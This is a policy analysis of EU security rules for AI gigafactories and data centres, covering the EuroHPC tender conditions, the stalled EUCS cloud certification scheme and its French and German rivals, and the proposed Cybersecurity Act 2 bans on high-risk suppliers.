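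Under Article 12b(5), the EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, or commit to buying access time of the same value. Participating countries must at least match the EU's share. If the EU had helped to pay for the equipment, EuroHPC JU would have owned the corresponding part for at least five years. EuroHPC JU chose to buy access time instead, so it will own none of the machines, and its control over them will depend on the contract.

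Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, and the other €4 billion depends on the EU budget from 2028. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, most of it private money. Because of the 17% limit, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion.

The selection is still under way. Eighteen Member States have signed the joint procurement agreement, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The deadline for large sites was 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium-scale sites to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to complete their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). When it launched the call, EuroHPC JU (2026) expected that it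 would choose the winners in early 2027 and that the sites would open within 18 months of selection.

### The security conditions

The recitals of the amending regulation contain little on security beyond general references to strategic interests. The binding rules are in Articles 2 and 12b, and most of the detail is in the tender. A bid must meet some of the tender's conditions to be eligible, and it earns points for meeting others.

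| Subject | EuroHPC Regulation as amended | Tender |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Article 12b(1): in a participating Member State | Site in the EU (eligibility); data from core operations stays in the EU (points) |
| Lead company | Article 2(3e): headquarters and control in the EU | Check of ultimate owners (eligibility) |
| Other members | Article 12b(3): limits on entities from non-participating countries | List of 64 eligible countries (eligibility) |
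| Suppliers | Article 12b(20): selection must address supply-chain security | Supply-chain plan (points) |
| Users | Article 12b(18)(a): prior approval of sensitive access agreements with third-country entities | Screening of all users (points) |
| Cyber and physical security | Article 12b(19): "security and trustworthiness" as a selection criterion | Security plans and certificates (points) |
| Defence and dual use | Article 12b(14)(c): special rules for EU access time on security projects | Enhanced measures for sensitive work (points) |

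The strictest ownership rule applies to the "coordinator", the company that leads the consortium. EuroHPC JU examines every layer of ownership, as well as vetoes, board seats and financial dependence. The "hosting entity", which operates the site, only has to be established in a participating Member State. An Irish subsidiary of an American cloud provider could apparently take that role, although its parent would still be subject to American court orders. The consortium would have to explain how it would keep such orders from reaching the site, and evaluators would score the explanation.

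Other members may come from countries such as the United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, but not from China or Russia. Under the main text of the tender, eligibility depends on where a member is established, so a Chinese company's German subsidiary might be eligible. The annexed guidance is stricter, and EuroHPC JU may have to terminate the contract if a contractor comes under the control of an ineligible country.

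The amended Regulation does not use the term "high-risk supplier", a category that CSA2 would regulate. Under Article 12b(20), a consortium without a technology supplier among its members must choose its suppliers by tender and apply the same country limits to them. These limits expressly cover the seller of the equipment but not its manufacturer, so a German distributor could perhaps qualify while delivering network switches made by a Chinese company. If a supplier is a member of the consortium, Article 12b(17)(h) requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.

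The rules on staff are firmer. A consortium may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies established outside the EU. Qualified staff of the coordinator or hosting entity must perform the critical work inside the EU. A consortium therefore cannot have a team in India or the United States administer the cluster overnight, as global cloud companies commonly do.

On cybersecurity, a bidder needs an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a dated plan to obtain one. It must also provide a post-quantum roadmap that lists where it uses cryptography and when it will migrate. For other data centres, such a roadmap is only a recommendation addressed to governments. Evaluators also look for confidential computing, tamper-evident logs, tested backups, and separate networks for training, storage and management.

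For the building, the tender calls for a site security plan with drawings of each layer of protection, physically separate halls, and at least three separate fibre routes. EN 50600 certification counts "if available". The tender also specifies that the site should run without the grid for around 48 to 72 hours, a duration the Implementing Regulation leaves open. By comparison, the Berlin outage of January 2026 lasted about 100 hours for the last customers.

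A consortium that hosts defence-related research or simulations of critical infrastructure must take "enhanced security measures", align with NIS2 and provide robust physical security. The reference to NIS2 adds little, because a company that sells computing on this scale would normally have to comply with it anyway. The tender does not require sites to be able to handle classified information, so a defence ministry could not assume that a gigafactory would accept its most sensitive work.

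### How much security counts in the ranking

EuroHPC JU rejects bids that fail its minimum requirements, but it awards points for most of the security conditions. Service quality and security together earn up to 15 of the 100 technical points, and a bidder needs at least 9. Supply-chain security earns up to 8, with a minimum of 4. The technical score makes up 40% of the quality score, which makes up half of the final score.

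A bidder with full marks on both criteria would therefore finish only two points out of 100 ahead of one that barely passed. Price is worth 25 points, so the two would tie if the weaker bidder offered the lowest price and its rival charged about 9% more. "EU added value", which includes legal and technological independence, is worth up to six points in the final score, but physical security and password protection contribute little to it.

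The thresholds matter more than the ranking because a bid that falls below them is rejected. Their effect depends on how strictly the evaluators mark. Like NIS2 and the AI Act, the tender does not specify what kind of attacker a site must withstand, so evaluators have no common measure for deciding whether a plan deserves 8 points or 9.

### One consortium from bid to operation

World Construction Network reports that the German construction group HOCHTIEF and cloud provider IONOS have formed a consortium that also includes utilities and security companies. If the consortium bid for a medium-scale site in Germany by the February deadline, the German government would first need to have committed money, because EuroHPC JU does not admit bids without a commitment from the host country.

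The consortium then names its coordinator, and the validation service of the EU's Research Executive Agency checks who controls that company. If HOCHTIEF takes the role, the check extends to its Spanish majority owner, ACS, and to ACS's own shareholders. The consortium must also show that its members have built and operated a data centre of at least 5 megawatts, one twenty-fourth of the power the full site would need.

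The security plans are part of an application of up to 300 pages. Five to seven independent technical experts advise on it, but the rules do not require any of them to be a security specialist. EuroHPC JU's executive director proposes a ranking, and its Governing Board, which includes the Commission and participating countries, selects the winners. The whole process relies on written documents and often takes place before there is a building to inspect.

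The winning consortium signs a framework contract, which serves as the "hosting agreement" in Article 12b(17). That article requires the agreement to give the Union "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the site and to set the eligibility of users from outside the EU. The consortium then has up to 18 months to get the first phase running. Public payments start only once the site has passed a technical audit. The audit would be the best time to test the site's defences, because the consortium will have spent its own money and received none from the public buyers. However, the tender describes the milestone in terms of installed equipment and readiness to operate, and does not mention a security test.

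A public governance body made up of the Commission and the paying countries oversees the site once it is running. Under Article 12b(18), the consortium needs this body's approval before it signs a sensitive access agreement with a third-country entity, changes the site's ultimate ownership, moves critical assets out of the EU or significantly changes the site's purpose. The body also monitors who uses the site and can suggest further checks.

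Each January, the hosting entity must submit an audit report and data on the use of the EU's access time, but Article 12b does not require regular tests of whether an intruder could get in. The framework contract could require them. Without such tests, the consortium's NIS2 supervisor would be the main outside body inspecting its cybersecurity, as at any other commercial data centre.

### Open access and valuable weights

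The political case for gigafactories rests on access. In its July 2025 proposal, the Commission promised to open them to researchers, public bodies, start-ups and industry across the Member States. Article 12b(15) makes the EU's share of computing time free for public bodies, certain EU-funded research and the innovation work of small and growing companies.

That share is smaller than the publicity suggests. In the first phase, a medium-scale site would receive €200 million in EU and national money over five years. At €2.40 per accelerator-hour, in line with the illustrative prices in the tender, this would buy continuous use of about 1,900 accelerators, less than 8% of the minimum of 25,000. Commercial customers would use most of the rest, and some of them may train models whose weights are worth stealing.

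Every additional user adds a login that someone could steal. In May 2020, several European research supercomputers, including ARCHER in Edinburgh, went offline after intruders entered with stolen user credentials. Research computing is exposed to this kind of attack because thousands of people at many universities log in remotely, using laptops that their home institutions secure to very different standards. Screening customers lets the operator identify them, but it does not help when a thief uses a legitimate doctoral student's account.

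The gigafactories would also give expert users direct access to the hardware, with fewer layers of software in between. This improves performance, but if one user tampers with a server's firmware, the tampering may affect the next user, so the operator has to check and reset each server between customers.

A developer of a leading model wants almost the opposite: few authorised people, narrow interfaces and strict limits on outgoing data. To accommodate both kinds of user, the tender's evaluators look for separate, dedicated areas for sensitive work, including zones with no connection to outside networks, each with its own user accounts, encryption keys and monitoring. A start-up in the open part of the site would then have no route to the model weights in the closed part.

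This is a sensible solution, but an operator that reserves 5,000 of its 25,000 accelerators for a closed zone cannot easily lend them to start-ups when the zone is idle. The zone would probably still share power, cooling and some technicians with the rest of the site. A developer with duties under Article 55 of the AI Act would also need the operator to commit by contract to the Code of Practice's controls, as in any rented hall. The tender lists proprietary AI models among the assets that customers must be able to control, but its detailed security criterion refers mostly to data and "sensitive workloads".

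### American customers and American chips

The European Commission argues in its explanatory memorandum to CADA that Europe's shortage of data centres forces European companies to send critical work to foreign cloud providers. Gigafactories would give these companies an alternative. To make the sites profitable, however, EuroHPC JU lets those foreign providers become "anchor customers", which rent a large block of capacity and resell it. Their services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions, although end-user screening still applies to them.

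*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, objects that the companies able to fill such large sites are likely to be the ones whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. It also questions the assumption that European demand will grow to fill facilities of this kind and size. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, supports gigafactories but asked in March for robust safeguards on who may join a consortium.

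EuroHPC JU argues that anchor customers help a site to open early and cover its costs, and it asks bidders for a dated plan to widen their customer base. The commercial argument is fair, since a half-empty site would soon need more public money. But data in a block run by an American provider would be about as exposed to American orders as data in that provider's own European data centres. The site would also depend on the provider for income. If a foreign government ordered the provider to leave, the consortium could suddenly lose a third of its revenue, and European customers elsewhere in the building might suffer even though nobody had touched their data.

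Dependence on foreign chips is harder to reduce. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, points out that the chips remain American. EuroHPC JU wants the latest accelerators and awards up to 15 technical points for measured performance, so a consortium that chose a slower European chip would lose points on that criterion. It encourages bidders to introduce European hardware by the second phase but does not require it. Article 3 of the amended Regulation contains the same compromise, calling for a European supply chain "as far as possible" while ensuring the use of the best components.

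This dependence creates two security risks. Tampered or faulty firmware could affect every server of the same type, and European engineers cannot fully inspect a design that the manufacturer keeps secret. A foreign government could also block new deliveries. Installed accelerators would keep working, but the site would gradually run short of spare parts and might stop receiving security updates. The tender calls for supplier commitments, a stock of spares and plans for export controls, which would reduce the effects of an interruption but not remove the dependence.

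EuroHPC JU expects more on software. Bidders should plan to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software running within four years of the site's opening. But the framework contract lasts about six and a half years, including up to 18 months of construction, so a consortium that used all the time available would run the European software for only about the last year.

### What a funding condition can harmonise

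The conditions for winning bidders would be more uniform than those under NIS2. Winners in Poland and Portugal, for example, would have answered the same tender and been selected by the same board, and they would follow the same model contract. Under Article 12b(17), Union law governs the agreement, and national law applies only where Union law leaves gaps. The EU did not have to persuade every Member State to change its legislation.

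Even so, the tender standardises the topics bidders must address more than the protection they must provide. Each consortium proposes its own perimeter, screening procedure and closed zones, and these become its commitments if it wins. Seven sites could end up with quite different levels of protection, all above the pass mark. EuroHPC JU could narrow the differences by publishing a common attacker profile and testing every site against it before the first payment.

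Public buyers have limited bargaining power. In the first phase, a medium-scale site would receive about €40 million a year from them, a modest sum for a project that will eventually cost billions. If the security terms cost more than the contract is worth, a consortium with enough private customers can build without the contract. The terms also apply only while the contract runs, and a data centre can operate for decades.

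A privately financed campus of the same size would have none of these duties, even if it held more valuable model weights. The tender could still influence it indirectly, because contractors that have designed a closed zone for a gigafactory can sell the same design elsewhere, and banks, insurers or public buyers can copy its terms. That would spread good practice, but each of them could leave out whatever it found too expensive.

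## Cloud security certification: the stalled EU scheme and its national rivals

Few cloud customers have the bargaining power of a gigafactory's public buyers, and almost none can send their own inspectors into a data centre. Certification lets customers all rely on the same auditor's findings instead. But EUCS, the EU's planned scheme for cloud services, was still unfinished in June 2026, and France and Germany use their own schemes.

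### How the EU makes a certification scheme

Under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, the Commission normally asks ENISA to draft a scheme and then adopts it as an implementing act. Eckhardt and Hoffmann (2025), in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse*, explain that the Commission cannot adopt a scheme until the committee that reviews implementing acts has given its opinion. A favourable opinion needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Italy and Spain have about 39% of the population, so with any fourth state they can block a favourable opinion. The Commission can then go to an appeal committee and adopt the scheme even if that committee gives no opinion, but it would be forcing a voluntary scheme on the governments of some of the largest member states.

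A scheme can have up to three assurance levels, which the Act defines partly by the attacker's skills and resources. "Basic" covers known basic risks, and auditors need only review documents. "Substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and auditors must check for publicly known weaknesses and test whether the security functions work. "High" covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and adds penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.

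Private firms or public bodies audit the services once a national accreditation body has confirmed that they are competent to do so. At the "high" assurance level, a national certification authority issues the certificate or authorises an auditor to issue it. Every Member State must recognise the resulting certificates.

Certification is voluntary by default, but NIS2 provides two ways to make it compulsory. A Member State may require essential and important entities to use certified products and services, and the Commission may impose a similar duty on categories of entities by delegated act. Eckhardt and Hoffmann cite a July 2024 draft of Germany's NIS2 law that would let the interior ministry order companies to use certified services where their exposure to risk required it. A voluntary cloud scheme could therefore become a condition for selling to hospitals or power companies, which is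 why governments and cloud providers have fought so hard over its contents.

### What EUCS would require

ENISA's *EUCS* (2023), a draft from May of that year, is the fullest public version of the planned scheme. It groups its requirements into 19 categories, including risk management, staff, physical security, cryptography and networks. ENISA split the "high" level in two, CS-EL3 and CS-EL4, which differ mainly in how they deal with foreign law.

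| Level | Entry to the server area | Separation of customers' network traffic | Foreign law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One proof of identity | Required, by any method | Contract under a Member State's law, with disputes heard in the EU |
| Substantial | Two kinds of proof, escorts for visitors, a log of entries | Required, by any method | As for basic |
| High (CS-EL3) | Also an intermediate zone, set hours and automatic monitoring of the log | For rented infrastructure, separate physical networks or strong encryption | Also a risk assessment, an option to keep all data in the EU, and supervision of staff outside it |
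| High (CS-EL4) | As for CS-EL3 | As for CS-EL3 | Also headquarters in the EU and no control from outside it |

If a technician had to repair a cooling pipe beside the accelerators, a badge could be enough to open the door at the "basic" level. At "substantial", the door would also need something like a PIN or a fingerprint. At "high", the technician could not go directly from a public area into the server hall, and could enter only during permitted hours. In a rented building, the technician usually works for the landlord, so does not count as the cloud provider's personnel. From "substantial" upwards, the provider would have to identify such people and escort them throughout their visit.

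The rule on network traffic would be harder for an AI data centre to meet. Two customers' accelerators may share network switches. At the lower levels, the provider can separate the customers' traffic through the switches' settings, although one wrong setting could expose it. At the "high" level, the provider would have to encrypt the traffic or give each customer a physically separate network. Encryption can slow a training run unless the network cards are built to handle it. Separate networks avoid this slowdown but make it harder to move idle accelerators between customers.

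The building rules also become more specific at higher assurance levels. Every provider must have a policy on fire, water, power failure and cooling. From "substantial" upwards, it must run the service from at least two locations that are an adequate distance apart and can support each other, and it must test this arrangement every year. At "high", it must also test its physical protection equipment every year and set how long the site must be able to run without outside utilities. ENISA did not specify the number of hours.

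The two-location rule suits email or file storage, which a provider can copy cheaply. A company that rents out 25,000 accelerators on a single campus would need comparable capacity elsewhere, or would have to persuade its auditor that a much smaller reserve is enough. Read strictly, the rule would keep many AI training services at the "basic" level even if their defences against intruders were excellent.

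EUCS would certify cloud services, so an operator that only rents out halls could not obtain a certificate, nor could a developer for a site that serves no customers. The scheme would still protect model weights on rented machines, because ENISA's definition of customer data includes whatever results from a customer's use of the service, such as weights trained there. The cryptography category covers data in storage and in transit but, like the equivalent point in the NIS2 rules, has no requirement for data in use.

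ENISA describes the attacker at the "high" assurance level as a highly skilled team that can recruit insiders and buy knowledge of undiscovered flaws. It acknowledges that no certificate can guarantee that a service will resist the very best teams if they are determined to attack that particular service, but certification may lead them to choose an easier target. That is less reassuring for the weights of a leading model, because a thief who wants that model has few other places to get it.

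### The dispute over ownership and foreign law

ENISA's public draft of December 2020 did not restrict who could own a cloud provider. The May 2023 draft added ownership restrictions at CS-EL4. The provider had to have its head office and global headquarters in the EU, and no company based elsewhere could control it, even through a veto. It also had to keep its operations in the EU, with limited exceptions, and ignore investigators' requests that were not based on EU or Member State law.

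Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not have met these terms in their own names. ITPro's *‘Big three’ cloud providers face business overhaul to continue EU operations* reported that they would have to work through joint ventures in which they held only a minority stake. Such a venture would have been the obvious way for an American company to reach the top level, though ENISA's text does not require one.

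France led the governments that wanted these rules, with support from Italy and Spain. The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland were among those opposed. Supporters were mainly worried about American orders to hand over data or cut off a service. EUISS, the EU's foreign policy research institute, points to Microsoft's suspected suspension of the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in May 2025. Microsoft has denied that it suspended its services to the court.

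Opponents worried about cost and choice. According to Cyber Daily, banks and start-ups wanted the scheme to focus more on technical security and less on politics. A bank whose systems run on an American cloud would face an expensive move if a regulator later made the top level compulsory. Eckhardt and Hoffmann see some benefit in promoting European services but consider sovereignty rules in EUCS legally problematic. They would instead put such rules in amended legislation on cybersecurity and public procurement.

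European ownership also gives less protection than its supporters sometimes suggest. In 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order requiring the French provider OVHcloud to hand over customer account data held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. A company that does business abroad can come under pressure there, whoever owns it. Ownership rules would still remove the most direct route to the data, which is an order to a foreign parent company that controls the whole service.

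Successive drafts weakened the scheme's sovereignty requirements. Skadden's *Latest draft of the European cybersecurity certification scheme* (2023) described a later version that kept the EU data storage requirement only for a new "high+" level. On 22 March 2024, a further draft dropped the requirement of independence from non-EU law, according to Reuters' *EU drops sovereignty requirements in cybersecurity certification scheme, document shows* (2024). Techzine's *EU drops sovereignty rules for U.S. cloud providers* reported that providers would only have to give customers information about location.

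The large American providers welcomed the change. Airbus, Orange, Capgemini and other European companies asked governments and the Commission to reject the draft, Tech Monitor reported. Orange and Capgemini had partly commercial motives, because they own Bleu, a company set up to sell Microsoft's cloud services under French control, and a European ownership rule would bring it customers. Airbus mainly buys cloud services, so its objection is stronger evidence that some users wanted the protection.

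Belgium, which chaired the Council in early 2024, then proposed letting non-EU providers obtain the highest certificate while allowing Member States to add sovereignty requirements for some organisations. Most governments supported this, according to Nordot's *Decision on cloud certification scheme delayed to mid-July* (2024), but France had asked what would happen to national schemes.

France had good reason to ask, because under the Cybersecurity Act a national certification scheme loses its effect once a European one covers the same services. A European scheme without ownership rules could therefore have displaced the French scheme, which has them. Experts were due to vote on EUCS on 18 June 2024, but the item was dropped from the agenda the weekend before. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* attributes this to the lack of Commission guidance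 on which criteria a Member State could add.

A new Commission took over the file that autumn. By January 2025 the scheme seemed likely to wait for the revision of the Cybersecurity Act, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU cyber security certification programme delayed* (2025). In June 2026 the European Commission promised to resume work on EUCS but gave no date. Once adopted, the technical scheme could supply evidence for CADA's Union assurance levels, which would cover sovereignty separately.

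### SecNumCloud and C5

While EUCS has stalled, customers have kept using the two national schemes that ENISA drew on most heavily. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, runs SecNumCloud, and its German counterpart, the BSI, publishes a catalogue of criteria called C5. The table compares SecNumCloud 3.2, from 2022, with the 2020 edition of C5.

| | SecNumCloud (France) | C5 (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
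| Legal force | Government policy requires it, or an equivalent, for the state's particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds | Health law generally requires it for patient data in the cloud; federal bodies use it when they buy |
| Foreign ownership | Non-EU shareholders may hold at most 24% each and 39% together | No limit; the provider must disclose which jurisdictions it is subject to |
| Audit | An approved evaluator inspects, and ANSSI grants or refuses the qualification | An independent auditor writes a report; the BSI issues no certificate |
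| Building | Public, private and sensitive zones, with two proofs of identity for sensitive ones | Two sites, fire compartments and an extinguishing or oxygen-reduction system |

The French ownership test is stricter in one respect than ENISA's was. Suppose an American investor holds 30% of a French cloud provider and the other shareholders can always outvote it. The provider could have reached CS-EL4, because nobody outside the EU controls it, but it would fail SecNumCloud's 24% limit. ENISA's test is fairer to a passive investor, but a fixed percentage is easier to check than the contracts and voting rights an assessor has to study under ENISA's test.

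Cloud services that use American technology can qualify for SecNumCloud. S3NS, which the French group Thales controls, obtained the qualification in December 2025 for a cloud based on Google's software. A US order to Google should not reach customers' data on that cloud, because Google does not run the service. But S3NS still needs Google's software updates, and a ban on supplying them would gradually weaken the cloud's security.

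C5 lets the customer decide whether a provider's exposure to foreign law is acceptable. The provider must explain where it processes data, have lawyers check any request from investigators, and tell the customer about the request where the law allows. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have C5 reports. A German hospital can therefore meet its legal duty with an American provider, but a French ministry with particularly sensitive data generally cannot use one.

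The form of the audit also affects what a customer learns. A type 1 C5 report assesses whether the controls are suitable on a given date. A type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. The auditor lists any failures, and the customer has to decide whether they matter. SecNumCloud gives a yes-or-no result that is valid for up to three years, subject to annual checks. This is more convenient for a small public body without security staff. An expert customer may prefer the C5 report, which could reveal, for instance, that a door alarm failed for two weeks.

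C5 is more specific about fire than EU law is. It specifies compartments that resist fire for at least 90 minutes and early detection that automatically cuts the power. An auditor applying these criteria to OVHcloud's SBG2 building in Strasbourg before the fire there would have had to report the missing extinguishing system. C5 also has an optional criterion of at least 48 hours' operation without outside power, whereas EUCS doesn't specify the period.

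### Selling in both countries

Suppose a European-owned cloud provider has one data centre near Paris and another near Frankfurt. It wants to run AI models for a French ministry and a German hospital group, and both customers will use both sites.

The provider hires an ANSSI-approved evaluator for the ministry and an auditor, usually from an accounting firm, for the hospitals. The evaluator inspects the sites, reads the procedures and tests the systems, and ANSSI reviews the findings and the provider's shareholders. The auditor collects samples covering several months. Both will examine the entry system in Frankfurt. The French evaluator will check whether the server hall is a "sensitive zone" requiring two proofs of identity, while the German auditor will check whether the entry controls worked throughout the period.

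A provider seeking both SecNumCloud and C5 can use the same locks, logs and staff training for each, but it has to pay for two audits, describe its controls in two formats, and update both sets of documents whenever it changes anything. ANSSI does not accept a C5 report in place of its own qualification, and a German hospital generally needs a C5 report by law even if its provider has a SecNumCloud qualification. This is an irritation for a large provider, but a young company with three security engineers may have to choose one country first.

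An American-owned provider has to duplicate much more. It can obtain a C5 report for its existing service, but to sell to the French ministry it would have to license its software to a company under European control, as Google has done. That company needs its own staff, administrator accounts and accelerators, and the accelerators cannot easily serve other customers when French demand is low.

EUCS would have replaced at least the technical part of both audits. ENISA also planned to reduce audit work for companies that build on someone else's cloud. If a developer sold access to a model from a certified cloud, its auditor would not need to examine the cloud's servers and building again, as long as the cloud's certificate was at the same level or higher.

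### What CSA2 would change

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) lists the "stalled implementation" of certification as one of four problems the new law should solve. The framework's first scheme, for products such as smart cards, was not ready until January 2024. Politics was part of the reason, but the European Commission's *Evaluation of the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA)* (2026) found that the agency struggled to fill specialist posts and keep up with demand, which led to delays.

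Under CSA2, ENISA would by default have twelve months to prepare a scheme after the Commission requests one. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the EU would have to evaluate each scheme at least every four years, and the Commission could revise or withdraw outdated ones. Regular revision would be useful for AI data centres, where hardware and attack methods change quickly.

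The deadline would probably not have prevented EUCS from stalling. ENISA's expert group started work in March 2020, and a complete draft was open for public review that December. Governments then spent years negotiating over the scheme, and a deadline for the drafters would not have obliged them to agree.

A more significant change for data centres is that a whole organisation could obtain a certificate for its "cyber posture", meaning its general ability to prevent and handle attacks. The European Commission wants companies to use the certificate to show that they comply with NIS2. A facility operator, which EUCS would leave out, could then offer tenants and supervisors a certificate recognised across the EU. A model developer might also seek one to reassure investors. But because the certificate would cover the company as a whole, a tenant would still need to know whether the auditor had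 visited the hall where the tenant's model weights are stored.

Under the Commission's CSA2 proposal, certification schemes would address only technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). This would rule out sovereignty requirements such as the ownership criteria in the 2023 draft. One political condition would remain under CSA2's separate rules on high-risk suppliers, which would bar companies from a designated country from obtaining certificates, however good their technical security. This would not affect American providers unless the EU designated the United States.

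CSA2 would also limit Member States' power to add certification requirements on a subject that a European scheme covers. France could argue that a purely technical EUCS does not cover ownership, and that it may therefore keep its 24% and 39% limits. Its separate technical audit would be much harder to defend. If the final text let France keep the ownership limits but not the audit, the provider with sites near Paris and Frankfurt would need only one technical audit and then, for customers in France, a check of its shareholders.

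## The revised Cybersecurity Act: restrictions on high-risk suppliers

Under NIS2, a data centre provider must assess its suppliers but may then buy from any of them. Title IV of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (CSA2, 2026) would let the Commission ban equipment from "high-risk suppliers" in all 18 NIS2 sectors. Title IV addresses "non-technical" risks, which come from who controls a supplier rather than from known flaws in its products. For example, a network switch may pass every security test even though a foreign government can order its manufacturer to add a back door in the next software update.

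### The 5G toolbox

The EU first tried a voluntary approach. In January 2020 the national cybersecurity authorities and the Commission agreed on the 5G toolbox, a set of measures for mobile networks. It recommended that governments assess how exposed each supplier was to foreign interference, keep high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of the network, and ensure that operators did not depend on a single supplier.

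By June 2023, according to the Commission, 24 Member States had adopted or were preparing laws that allowed them to restrict suppliers, but only 10 had imposed any restrictions. The Commission concluded then that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers, but it could not require governments to act on that conclusion. Sweden had excluded both companies from its new 5G networks in 2020. Germany reached an agreement with its operators only in 2024, and gave them until the end of 2029 to replace Chinese management software outside the network core.

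These figures are good evidence that recommendations did not produce a common policy, but weaker evidence that networks in the other 17 countries were unsafe. Some of those governments had little Chinese equipment to remove, and others may have judged the risk acceptable. The European Commission argues that such differences leave some Member States more vulnerable and that the effects spread to the rest. It considered issuing more voluntary toolboxes, or making only the 5G measures binding, before choosing a framework for all 18 sectors.

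### From a risk assessment to a ban

| Step | Who decides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 99) | The NIS Cooperation Group, at the request of the Commission or at least three Member States | Six months to finish; the Commission can do its own in an emergency |
| Designation of a country (Article 100) | The Commission | "Serious and structural" non-technical risk |
| List of suppliers (Article 104) | The Commission | Check of location, ownership and control |
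| Key ICT assets (Article 102) | The Commission | The risk assessment shows significant risk |
| Bans and other measures (Article 103) | The Commission | Study of economic effects and alternative suppliers |
| Enforcement (Articles 112–115) | National NIS2 supervisors | Fines under national law, up to the EU maximum |

The risk assessment covers one supply chain, such as that for the equipment that controls cooling in data centres. National experts identify the likely attackers and the weak points, and propose which assets should count as "key". The Commission can also start examining a country without an assessment, for example after a Member State makes a public statement about it.

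Before designating a country, the Commission must consider whether companies there have to tell the government about software flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them. It must also consider whether courts and democratic controls could correct the problem, whether hackers operate from the country while its government fails to cooperate, and what EU, national or international reports have found. The bill names no country, but since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws to its government within two days.

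The criteria fit the United States less well. They do not include court orders for customers' data or export controls on chips, although either could be considered in a risk assessment. CSA2 therefore mainly targets sabotage and espionage through equipment, and it does not address most of Europe's dependence on American cloud providers.

Designating a country would affect every company established there and every company controlled by that country, its companies or its nationals. If China were designated, a German firm with a Chinese owner would be a high-risk supplier. Read literally, the rule would also cover an American manufacturer's subsidiary in Shenzhen. High-risk suppliers would lose access to European cybersecurity certificates and could no longer help write European cybersecurity standards. They also could not supply components for key assets through public procurement or EU-funded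 projects. This restriction would apply in addition to the tender conditions for gigafactories.

*EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes key ICT assets as components, systems or services whose failure or manipulation could significantly affect a critical sector. The Commission would have to consider how essential the asset is, whether an incident could disrupt supply chains across the single market or leak data, and whether only a few companies make it. Having few suppliers makes an asset more critical, but it also makes a ban harder to comply with.

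The Commission draws up a list of suppliers for each ban and publishes it during the transition period. A data centre operator could therefore know that it must remove certain equipment but not yet know which manufacturers the ban covers.

The Commission would take its decisions as implementing acts, but governments would have less control over these than over certification schemes. If there is no qualified majority for or against a draft, the Commission may adopt it unless at least 14 of the 27 governments oppose it, in which case the Commission can still refer the draft to an appeal committee. A government could therefore have to enforce a ban that it and 12 others had voted against.

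### The supplier's rights

A supplier has the right to see the Commission's preliminary findings on its ownership and to respond before it goes on the list. If the supplier withholds information, the Commission may assume that the designated country controls it. A listed supplier can ask for a new assessment when its ownership changes, and it can challenge the listing in the EU courts.

The company can also pay a fee to apply for an exemption, and the Commission must answer within nine months. The company must provide clear evidence that its safeguards rule out "any possible exercise of undue interference" by the designated country. That standard is very hard to meet, since no manufacturer can prove that its government will never give it a secret order. A maker of simple sensors that never connect to a network might succeed. A maker of switches that need regular software updates would probably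 have to hand control of the updates to someone else. The Commission can set a time limit on an exemption and make it conditional on regular audits.

The Commission can also ban components from a single company without designating its country. It can do so in "exceptional circumstances", if the company's components pose a significant risk to at least three Member States. Such a ban would be broader in one respect, because the text does not limit it to key assets. The company has a right to be heard, but only suppliers from designated countries can use the exemption procedure.

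### Measures short of a ban, and the fines

The Commission could impose milder measures than a ban. It could require operators to tell supervisors who supplies their key assets, or to buy from more than one supplier. It could prohibit data transfers to countries outside the EU and remote processing from those countries, restrict outsourcing, and require that staff vetted by national authorities run or maintain the service. It could also order technical measures, such as separate network segments, hardware and software tests, and the disabling of remote access, all subject to an outside audit.

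These measures do not require a designated country or a list of suppliers, so the Commission could forbid remote maintenance of cooling controls from anywhere outside the EU, including the United States or Japan. For an AI data centre, this might improve security more than banning one manufacturer, because a thief can misuse a remote connection wherever the equipment comes from. It would also seriously inconvenience operators whose suppliers have all their specialists outside the EU.

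The company that uses the equipment would pay the fines. The maximum would be 7% of its group's worldwide annual turnover for breaching a ban, 1% for breaching the transparency rules and 2% for breaching the other measures. A colocation company with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €21 million for keeping banned equipment, and a cloud group with a turnover of €200 billion up to €14 billion. National law would set the rules on fines within these limits.

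Supervisors could inspect sites and demand a machine-readable list of a product's components, including parts its suppliers bought from others. Few data centre operators could produce such a list today for every pump controller and power supply on a campus.

### A deadline for mobile networks, discretion for everyone else

Annex II of the bill itself sets out the key assets of mobile, fixed and satellite networks, and Article 110 requires operators to remove high-risk suppliers' components from those assets. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months from the publication of the relevant list. The explanatory memorandum counts the 36 months from the law's entry into force instead, but the article would prevail. Under the Commission's text, there can be no list until the Commission has designated a country, so the 36 months would not start automatically.

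Data centres have no such annex and no fixed deadline. The Commission would decide whether to act, what to ban and how long operators would have to comply, subject only to "appropriate" transition periods and a review at least every 36 months. It could also limit a measure to companies above a certain size.

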